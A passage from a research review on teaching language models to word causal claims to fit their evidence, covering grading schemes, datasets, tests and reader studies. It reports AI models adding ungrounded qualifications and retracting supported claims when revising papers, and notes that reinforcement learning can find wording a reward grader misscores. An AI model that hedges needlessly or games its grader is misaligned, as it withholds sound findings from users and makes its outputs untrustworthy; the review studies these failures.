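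| Small trial: researchers randomly assign 40 adults; the 95% interval runs from 5 points lower to 1 point higher | Daily coffee may have lowered depression scores in a trial of 40 adults, but the trial was too small to rule out no effect. | A trial found that coffee has no effect on depression. |
| Large trial: researchers randomly assign 4,000 adults and few drop out; the interval runs from 2.3 to 1.7 points lower | In a trial of 4,000 adults, daily coffee lowered depression scores by about 2 points. | Coffee was linked with lower depression scores. |

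The cohort and the small trial both call for a hedged causal claim, but for different reasons. More participants would make the small trial more convincing but wouldn't remove the effect of an unmeasured factor in the cohort. The wording should therefore name the specific weakness. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) offers a suitable checklist of three items, which are a statement that the evidence doesn't establish causation, a specific reason why not, and a proposal for further research. In a short summary, the reason matters most. Requiring all three in every summary would add pointless warnings to summaries of the large trial.

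Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, suggests a useful format for specifying the permitted wording. Before revising a manuscript, the writer draws up a "claim-preservation contract" listing the claims the evidence allows, the claims it rules out and the qualifications that must stay. Evidence takes priority over a journal's requirements, which take priority over general writing advice such as brevity. The framework is conceptual, and Rudkin does not claim that it improves writing, but an evidence sheet with the same fields could accept several good sentences instead of one. Developers would also have to set a policy on causal verbs for observational studies, since journals and researchers disagree about them.

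The verbs in the abstracts should vary independently of the study design. Some survey abstracts should contain the claim that coffee "reduces" depression, and some large-trial abstracts should contain "was associated with". Otherwise the model could succeed by copying the abstract's verb, regardless of the study's methods.

The developer can train the model to choose between the same two sentences given different evidence. "Coffee was associated with lower scores" is the better answer when the evidence is a survey, and "coffee lowered scores" is the better answer when it is a large trial. Because each sentence is the better answer half the time, the training doesn't reward a general preference for caution or boldness.

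The model might learn the invented results as facts. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on new knowledge increased hallucination. Using fictional treatments in most sheets would limit the damage, and the developer could check for any remaining damage by asking the model about coffee without supplying a document.

### Scoring the summaries

A simple score uses three grades of causal wording, with 1 for correlational, 2 for hedged causal and 3 for direct causal. The licensed grades for the coffee sheets are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the model's error is

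error = average over the sheets of |grade of the model's wording − licensed grade|.

A model that always wrote "may lower" would have an average error of (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, while one that always wrote "associated with" or always wrote "lowers" would have an average error of 1. The average can therefore make uniform hedging look like partial success. Counting the sets in which the model gets all four grades right as well is better, because a model that always used the same wording would get no sets right, and one that chose between the three grades at random would get about one in 81. Certainty, scope and advice need separate scores.

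The grader's task is easier than it would be with real papers, because a person has already judged the evidence while writing the sheet and the grader only has to classify the wording. Even that is hard for small models. Wright and Augenstein detected exaggerated press releases more accurately by grading the abstract and the press release separately than by training a model to compare them directly, but their best macro-F1 was only 0.61. The models made the most mistakes when one text made a direct causal claim and the other a hedged one, which is the distinction between the large trial and the cohort.

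For certainty, Belem and colleagues got better results from direct comparison. Their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each pair of texts twice, once in each order, and chose the more certain one. People agreed only weakly on this task (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25), but the judge's choices correlated with the average human view at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The two studies don't really conflict, because Wright and Augenstein's exaggeration labels came from separate grades and they had only 100 pairs to train the direct comparison. A developer could sensibly use separate categories for causal content and direct comparison for certainty.

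A developer who wants a dedicated grader could adapt the method in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to score scientific writing. In a second stage, the model reconsiders its score. It gets the largest reward for correcting a mistake and a heavy penalty for changing a correct score. For reports that draw on many papers, the developer could use SmoothScore, from Singha Roy and colleagues, with a separate check for needless caution.

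The final test needs a different grader from the one that supplies the reward, preferably with some human checks. Reinforcement learning tends to find wording that the reward grader scores incorrectly, and a test using the same grader wouldn't detect those errors.

### What the existing data can contribute

Several public datasets could help, including one from interpretability, the study of how models work internally. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) grades 185 claims from that field. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. For example, researchers often write that a model "encodes" a fact when a probe can recover it from the model's hidden states. "Encodes" can imply that the model uses the fact, but the probe shows only that the fact is recoverable.

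| Data | Size | Field | What the labels cover | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts with and without spin, used by Yun and colleagues | 30 pairs | cancer trials | presence of spin | two trained evaluators reached a consensus |
| Sentences used by Wright and Augenstein | 5,137 | health abstracts and press releases | causal strength of the wording | kappa of 0.98 on a small trial batch of abstracts |
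| Press releases matched with abstracts by Wright and Augenstein | 663 pairs | health | exaggerated, equal or played down | expert labels |
| Findings from Wührl and colleagues | 800 pairs | biology, computer science, medicine, psychology | causality, certainty, generality, sensationalism | kappa of about 0.2 for the first three |
| Claims from James and colleagues | 10,641 | machine learning | overstatement relative to the paper | language-model labels; alpha of 0.62 with two people on 30 claims |
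| Questions from Polzak and colleagues | 284 | ten medical specialties | reviewers' conclusion, with a GRADE rating where available | expert reviews |
| *Causality is Key* | 185 claims | interpretability | gap between wording and method | no human agreement figure to rely on |

The labelled sentences are best for training the grader, because their labels describe wording, not evidence. The spin pairs would be more useful as a test, because there are too few to train on and they all come from trials that found no significant benefit. A model trained on them could learn to play down every trial's results.

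The findings from Wührl and colleagues cover more fields, but their annotators often disagreed about the labels. Only 45.5% of the pairs had the same causal label in the paper and in the news story or tweet, and some of the apparent changes are probably labelling errors. James and colleagues handled disagreement by training on about 160,000 individual scores instead of one average per claim, so that their models could learn from the spread of scores.

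None of these datasets keeps the finding fixed while changing the design, so developers would have to write the evidence sheets themselves. Polzak's team spent about 20 minutes preparing each question. If a finding with four sheets took twice as long, 500 findings would take about 330 hours and produce 2,000 sheets, which equals the number of questions Liu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback.

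### Tests that separate learning from imitation

A model could do well on sheets like those in its training data by learning that the word "survey" goes with "associated with". To test for this, the developer can keep the topic and change one piece of evidence at a time. If researchers in a new coffee abstract assigned the coffee instead of letting participants choose it, the model should switch to a causal verb. If only the number of participants rises from 40 to 4,000, and the interval narrows to match, the model should drop its hedge about chance. The developer can also change only the source's verbs, a check modelled on one in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, and the model's wording should stay the same.

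Changing the topic while keeping the evidence the same tests whether the model relies on what sounds plausible. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found that models were more likely to accept one statement as the explanation of another when the two shared words or concepts, even without a causal link. Larger models were better at spotting valid explanations but also more prone to this mistake. The model should therefore write "associated with" for the same survey design, whether the survey links exercise to fitness or coffee to shoe size. It may add that other research shows exercise improves fitness, but it shouldn't attribute that finding to the survey.

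The hardest test is to hold out whole fields, for example by training on medicine and psychology and then testing on economics and interpretability. Interpretability researchers rarely run randomised trials, but they change a model's internal states and observe the effect. A model that has learned to link "randomised" with "causes" would fail on these studies, while one that has learned to check whether the researchers changed the supposed cause themselves might succeed. James and colleagues kept papers from one of their two conferences out of training, but both conferences cover machine learning, so theirs is a much weaker test.

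The developer also needs two comparisons. The first hides the details of the study design from the trained model. If the model still chooses the wording that the design supports, it must be inferring the answer from the abstract's style or topic. The second gives the untrained model the same rules in a prompt. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, full documents and careful instructions together more than halved the share of overstated conclusions, so training is worthwhile only if it does better than that on fields the model hasn't practised.

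## Checking for needless hedging and for what readers conclude

A model trained on evidence sheets could pass a test for overclaiming by hedging every sentence. Suppose a developer tests it on 100 findings, 60 from large trials that support a causal verb and 40 from surveys that don't. If the model writes "may be linked with" every time, it makes no overclaims but understates all 60 trial results. A score that counts only overclaims would rank it above a model that overstated two survey findings and worded the other 98 correctly.

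The developer therefore needs two error rates: the share of weakly supported claims whose wording is too strong, and the share of well-supported claims whose wording is too weak. Dividing by all claims instead would hide needless caution in a test set made up mostly of surveys.

It is hard to lower one rate without raising the other. Yona and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's confidence separated right from wrong medical answers with an AUROC of at most 0.79. At that level, a confidence cutoff that adds hedges to most wrong answers will also add them to many right ones.

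### Defensive writing

In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured needless caution in current systems. They call a change to a text *defensive* when it narrows or questions the text's claims without support in the material the model received. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT, so no chatbot had shaped the wording. Eight GPT versions and four models from other developers then revised each paragraph to "hold up under peer review". The models saw only the paragraph and a sentence about where it came from.

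A coding model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared every sentence of the revision with the original paragraph and counted three kinds of *ungrounded qualification*:

- a statement that the results do not show something, such as "these gains do not by themselves establish" a conclusion
- a limitation or alternative explanation that the original does not mention
- a vague restriction such as "in the evaluated settings".

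The main measure is

rate = 100 × (sentences with an ungrounded qualification) ÷ (words in the text).

The coding model also listed each original's claims and recorded what happened to them. A claim counted as softened if the revision made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the revision denied that the researchers had shown it. The table omits GPT-5.4 and two of the older GPT versions.

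| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original researchers | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
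| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added about one ungrounded qualification for every hundred words and retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. Most of the rise across GPT versions came from statements about what the results do not show. Vague restrictions, which can fairly describe what researchers tested, increased much less.

In another test, the models wrote new paragraphs from a list of a paper's methods and results, including unfavourable results. Astra still added an unsupported qualification to every discussion paragraph, so missing information doesn't fully explain its caution.

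### What triggers it

When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish a paragraph, none of the 12 added more qualifications than the researchers had used. Astra's rate fell to 0.03. Any request to check the claims brought the qualifications back, even if it didn't mention reviewers:

| Request | Astra: qualifications per 100 words | Astra: claims softened | Astra: claims retracted | GPT-5.5: qualifications | Claude Opus 5.5: qualifications |
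|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make it hold up under peer review | 0.77 | 33% | 6.2% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 0.61 | 31% | 6.6% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 0.39 | 31% | 3.1% | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The last request is the obvious one for a developer to try because it covers both overstatement and understatement. It roughly halved Astra's qualifications and retractions but barely changed how many claims Astra softened, and it didn't help GPT-5.5. The models saw only one paragraph, not the evidence, so they couldn't follow the request properly. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, instructions worked best when the model also had the full documents.

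Asking models to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect of any single prompt and led even GPT-4o to add qualifications. Asking them to maximise the paper's chance of acceptance had much less effect, so the models seem to respond more to expected criticism than to the stakes.

Criticism from the model itself had an even larger effect. Liao and colleagues had four models review the paragraph and then revise it in response. After one round, the three GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the original claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length. A developer who has an agent criticise and revise its own reports should check how the claims change between drafts.

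### Whether the caution is justified

Some of these changes may correct overclaiming. To find out, two PhD students compared Astra's revisions with the full papers, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. They examined 58 claims, most of which the coding model had marked as retracted, and agreed that Astra had changed 48. The table covers the 39 changes where they also agreed about the original claim. The rows don't always add up because the students sometimes disagreed about the change.

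| Original claim | Changes | Both judged warranted | Both judged unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted by the paper | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| An explanation the results neither confirm nor refute | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Supported by the paper | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions, and none of those 18 affected a claim that both considered supported. In one warranted case, the researchers had explained a result by saying that some datasets were simpler. Astra correctly wrote that the comparisons did not separate text length from other differences between datasets. In an unnecessary change, Astra questioned whether summaries from the journal *eLife* simplified research more than others did, although the paper's readability scores confirmed that they did.

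The added qualifications were less useful. The students judged 60 of them, 36 by Astra and 12 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 of the 60 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. A redundant qualification is accurate but gives a careful reader no new information, often because the original had already limited the claim.

Astra therefore seems fairly good at recognising overstated claims but poor at leaving the rest of a paragraph alone. This conclusion applies mainly to retractions, because the students checked few softened claims, even though Astra softened claims nearly five times as often as it retracted them under the original prompt. The retraction rate may also be too high, since the coding model marked retractions in 46 of the 58 cases, while at least one student saw a retraction in only 28. Astra still had the most retractions when two other models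 did the coding.

The sample was small and came from one field, and each model revised each paragraph only once. GPT-5.1 and later versions ran with high reasoning effort, so longer reasoning, rather than changes in training, may explain part of the rise. The coding was fairly reliable, catching 97% of the ungrounded qualifications that Liao and colleagues planted as a test and wrongly flagging 6% of other planted sentences.

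Automating the check against the papers was much less successful. Liao and colleagues gave a judge model each paper's list of results and asked which claims the evidence supported. Two other students agreed with the judge on 9 of 12 claims it labelled supported, but on none of the 12 it labelled overstated or contradicted. Developers can use a program to count added qualifications, but for now people should decide which ones are needless.

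### The danger of using AI reviewers as a reward

Using an AI reviewer's scores as the reward for training a model to write reports could teach the model to hedge needlessly. Liao and colleagues tested how two reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, responded to qualifications. When another model deleted only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 revisions, the reviewers' overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell by 0.82 on average, and their scores for soundness fell by 1.12.

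The overall score may have fallen partly because the deletions removed content, since it dropped by 1.24 where they were longest and by 0.41 where they were shortest. The reviewers criticised Astra's more qualified revisions as too cautious roughly five times as often as its polished versions, yet scored them higher even when they made that criticism.

Four senior PhD students read 20 paragraphs, half in Astra's polished version and half in its more qualified one. They rated the qualified versions harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 for ease, out of 7) and more effortful (3.60 against 2.55). They also thought the researchers sounded less certain in those versions (3.38 against 4.35, out of 5), which is an improvement only where the original claim was too strong. All four answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the added caution didn't stop them from understanding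 the text, but four people are too few to represent readers in general.

A model rewarded by such reviewers could learn to add disclaimers that make its reports worse for people. But other AI reviewers penalise hedging. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a more confident and a more cautious style while keeping the scientific content. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately.

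All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the confident version most strongly, scoring it higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. For 21% of papers, only the confident version scored high enough for acceptance, and for 2.8%, only the cautious version did. Most differences were no more than one point out of ten, but that can decide the outcome for a borderline paper.

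Further edits showed that the hedges mattered more than the boosters. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three reviewers tested, while removing boosters made a clear difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered scores, perhaps because phrases like "clearly appears to" make a paper sound incoherent.

The two studies probably disagree because they changed different things. The qualifications that Liao and colleagues removed often named a specific gap in the evidence, such as an effect the comparison did not isolate. Macharla Vasu and colleagues mostly added words such as "appears" and "tends to", which make a sentence sound less certain without giving a reason. Liao and colleagues' reviewers also saw only a paragraph and were told to check whether its claims matched the evidence there, while Macharla Vasu and colleagues'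 reviewers assessed whole papers. The cautious rewrites may also have changed some content, since they scored lower than the confident ones on an automatic test of factual consistency (0.895 against 0.965).

If this explanation is right, a model trained on AI reviews could learn to write confident verbs followed by long disclaimers. Before using any reviewer as a reward, a developer should test it on pairs of texts that differ only in their hedges, where the evidence requires the hedge in some pairs but not in others. A suitable reviewer would prefer the hedged version only when the evidence requires it.

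### What people think a model knows

A sentence can match its evidence and still give readers the wrong impression. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people could judge a model's answers from its wording. Their 301 American participants read answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants saw either multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 or trivia questions answered by a GPT-4o model. The questions were hard enough that few participants could rely on their own knowledge.

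With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The table compares the AUROC of their estimates with that of the models' own confidence, taken from token probabilities:

| Model and questions | Readers' estimates | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o model, trivia | 0.59 | 0.78 |

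The models thus contained useful information about their own reliability that their wording did not convey. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than others.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation. People trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least, so they understood the hedges. But they trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text didn't help them spot errors. A developer who compares two models' wording should therefore keep the answers about the same length. Otherwise, the model that writes more may seem more reliable.

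To estimate the effect of matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the certainty of the explanation happened to match the model's confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates of whether the model was right were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the readers' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Readers had learned when to doubt the model but had no other way to find the right answer. Matched wording is therefore most useful to readers who can look something up or ask someone else.

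### What people do with a hedge

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) let participants use other sources. They randomly assigned 404 people to four groups and asked each person eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. One of those three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

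People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than those who saw no hedges (75% against 81%) and answered correctly more often (73% against 64%). The general hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. People without AI did about as well as the first-person group (74% correct), which isn't surprising since the AI was wrong half the time.

Because the hedges were random, the experiment also shows the cost of a needless one. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct, first for AI answers without a hedge and then for answers with one:

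| Type of hedge | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% → 89% | 44% → 52% |
| General | 95% → 83% | 33% → 48% |

A general hedge on a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, but on a right answer it lowered accuracy by about 12. If those effects held elsewhere, putting a general hedge on every answer would help readers only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold would be about 74%. If an AI that was right 90% of the time hedged every answer, it would lower its readers' accuracy by about 2 points with first-person hedges and 9 with general ones.

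These break-even points are rough, with wide margins of error, and Kim and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. People who saw a hedge on every answer might also learn to ignore it. But the calculation shows why a developer should measure readers' accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. An average over both would hide the harm that hedging does to people who received a correct answer.

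First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. People rated their willingness at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 without hedges and 3.4 with general hedges. A company that trained its model on user satisfaction could therefore end up removing the hedges that helped users most.

The exact phrase can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the study that found human raters biased against uncertain text, also measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by each of many phrases:

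| Phrase before the answer | People who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| I am certain it's | 96% |
| I'm pretty certain it's | 80% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |

The percentages rise in steps of 4, so each probably comes from about 25 judgments. Gaps such as the one between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" may therefore be mostly noise, but the drop to 4% is too large for that. In Kim's experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers. Those answers included an explanation and links to sources, which may have outweighed the hedge. A test that shows readers only a short phrase could therefore exaggerate how much a hedge affects them in a real answer.

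### How people read causal verbs

Many readers don't distinguish between causal phrases the way researchers do. Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, ran four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines such as "being breast fed makes children behave better". According to *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, the participants did not consistently distinguish between conditional ("might cause"), ambiguous and correlational wording.

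This affects what counts as exaggeration. When Adams and colleagues reanalysed the data from Sumner's 2014 study of health news, they no longer counted changes between these three categories as exaggeration. Fradera (2017) reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that only a fifth of the articles then contained an exaggeration. Like Wang and Yu's merged categories, this looser standard is better suited to testing what readers conclude than to checking a summary against its source.

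*Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial, also offers a simple measure for headlines. It grouped them as strongly causal or cautious, following the distinctions readers make. A headline was aligned if it was strongly causal and the evidence experimental, or cautious and the evidence correlational. Editing the headlines of press releases raised the share of aligned news headlines from 52% to 56%. Because the measure counts a cautious headline about an experiment as an error, a model couldn't get a perfect score by always being cautious.

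Readers can infer more than a carefully worded claim states. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people inferred causes from statements of association, and that the direction depended on the phrasing. People took "X is associated with Y" to mean that Y causes X, but took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. A reader could therefore take "coffee is associated with depression" to mean that depression makes people drink coffee, and adding "an increased risk of" before "depression" could reverse that reading.

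*Communicating research findings* found that many readers saw little causal difference between "predicts", "increased with" and "affects". Readers' existing beliefs about the subject also influenced how causal they thought a claim was. The study used a convenience sample and only three topics, so other subjects might produce different results. Still, developers have reason to test familiar and unfamiliar subjects separately, because readers who already believe in a cause may see it no matter which verb is used.

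### How people and models read general statements

Readers also differ in how widely they think a conclusion applies. *Generics in science communication* compared 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used five-point scales to rate how widely 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine applied and how credible they were. Each conclusion appeared in three forms: a generic statement such as "statins reduce the risk" of heart problems, the same statement in the past tense, and a version with "might" or "the study suggests".

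The table shows how each group's ratings of the generic statements differed from those of laypeople:

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists who write "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public will take it to mean. The models interpreted generic statements more broadly than either group and rated them much more credible. So a judge model's high rating of a generic statement is poor evidence that people will find it convincing. The study tested only two models and collected 50 responses from each through repeated runs, so the results don't represent the range of AI judges.

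Across all groups, the past tense lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points but slightly raised credibility, by 0.05. Hedging lowered the ratings of how widely a finding applied by a similar amount (0.30), but it also lowered credibility, by 0.14. For a solid result from one sample, "coffee drinkers in the survey reported less depression" may therefore work better than "coffee might reduce depression".

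When asked how to report a significant result of medium size, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic form. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic form 52% of the time, often with the explanation that this wording was clear and direct. Many people disliked "might", and one objected that nobody needs a study to say that something might work. Respondents to the GRADE survey made the same complaint about "may". These complaints support naming the source of a claim instead of just adding a weak verb.

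### An acceptance checklist

Before releasing a model trained to match its wording to its evidence, a developer could run the checks below. No published standard sets pass marks for them. A sensible rule would be that the model must overclaim clearly less than it did before this training and do no meaningfully worse on the other measures. The last three checks need people, because AI judges respond to hedges and general statements differently from human readers.

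| What to check | Measure |
|---|---|
| Overclaims | share of weakly supported claims worded more strongly than the evidence allows |
| Needless caution | share of well-supported claims worded more weakly than the evidence allows |
| Placement of hedges | cMFG, together with the correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence |
| Added doubts | ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, for requests to polish and requests to check the claims |
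| The reward model's bias | change in its score when only the hedges change, with separate results for warranted and needless hedges |
| Retreat from sound claims | share of supported claims softened or retracted, as judged by people who have read the full source |
| Readers' trust | calibration error and AUROC of readers' estimates that each answer is right, with answer length held constant |
| Readers' conclusions | share of correct final answers when the model is right and when it is wrong, and share of readers' own summaries that claim more than the source |
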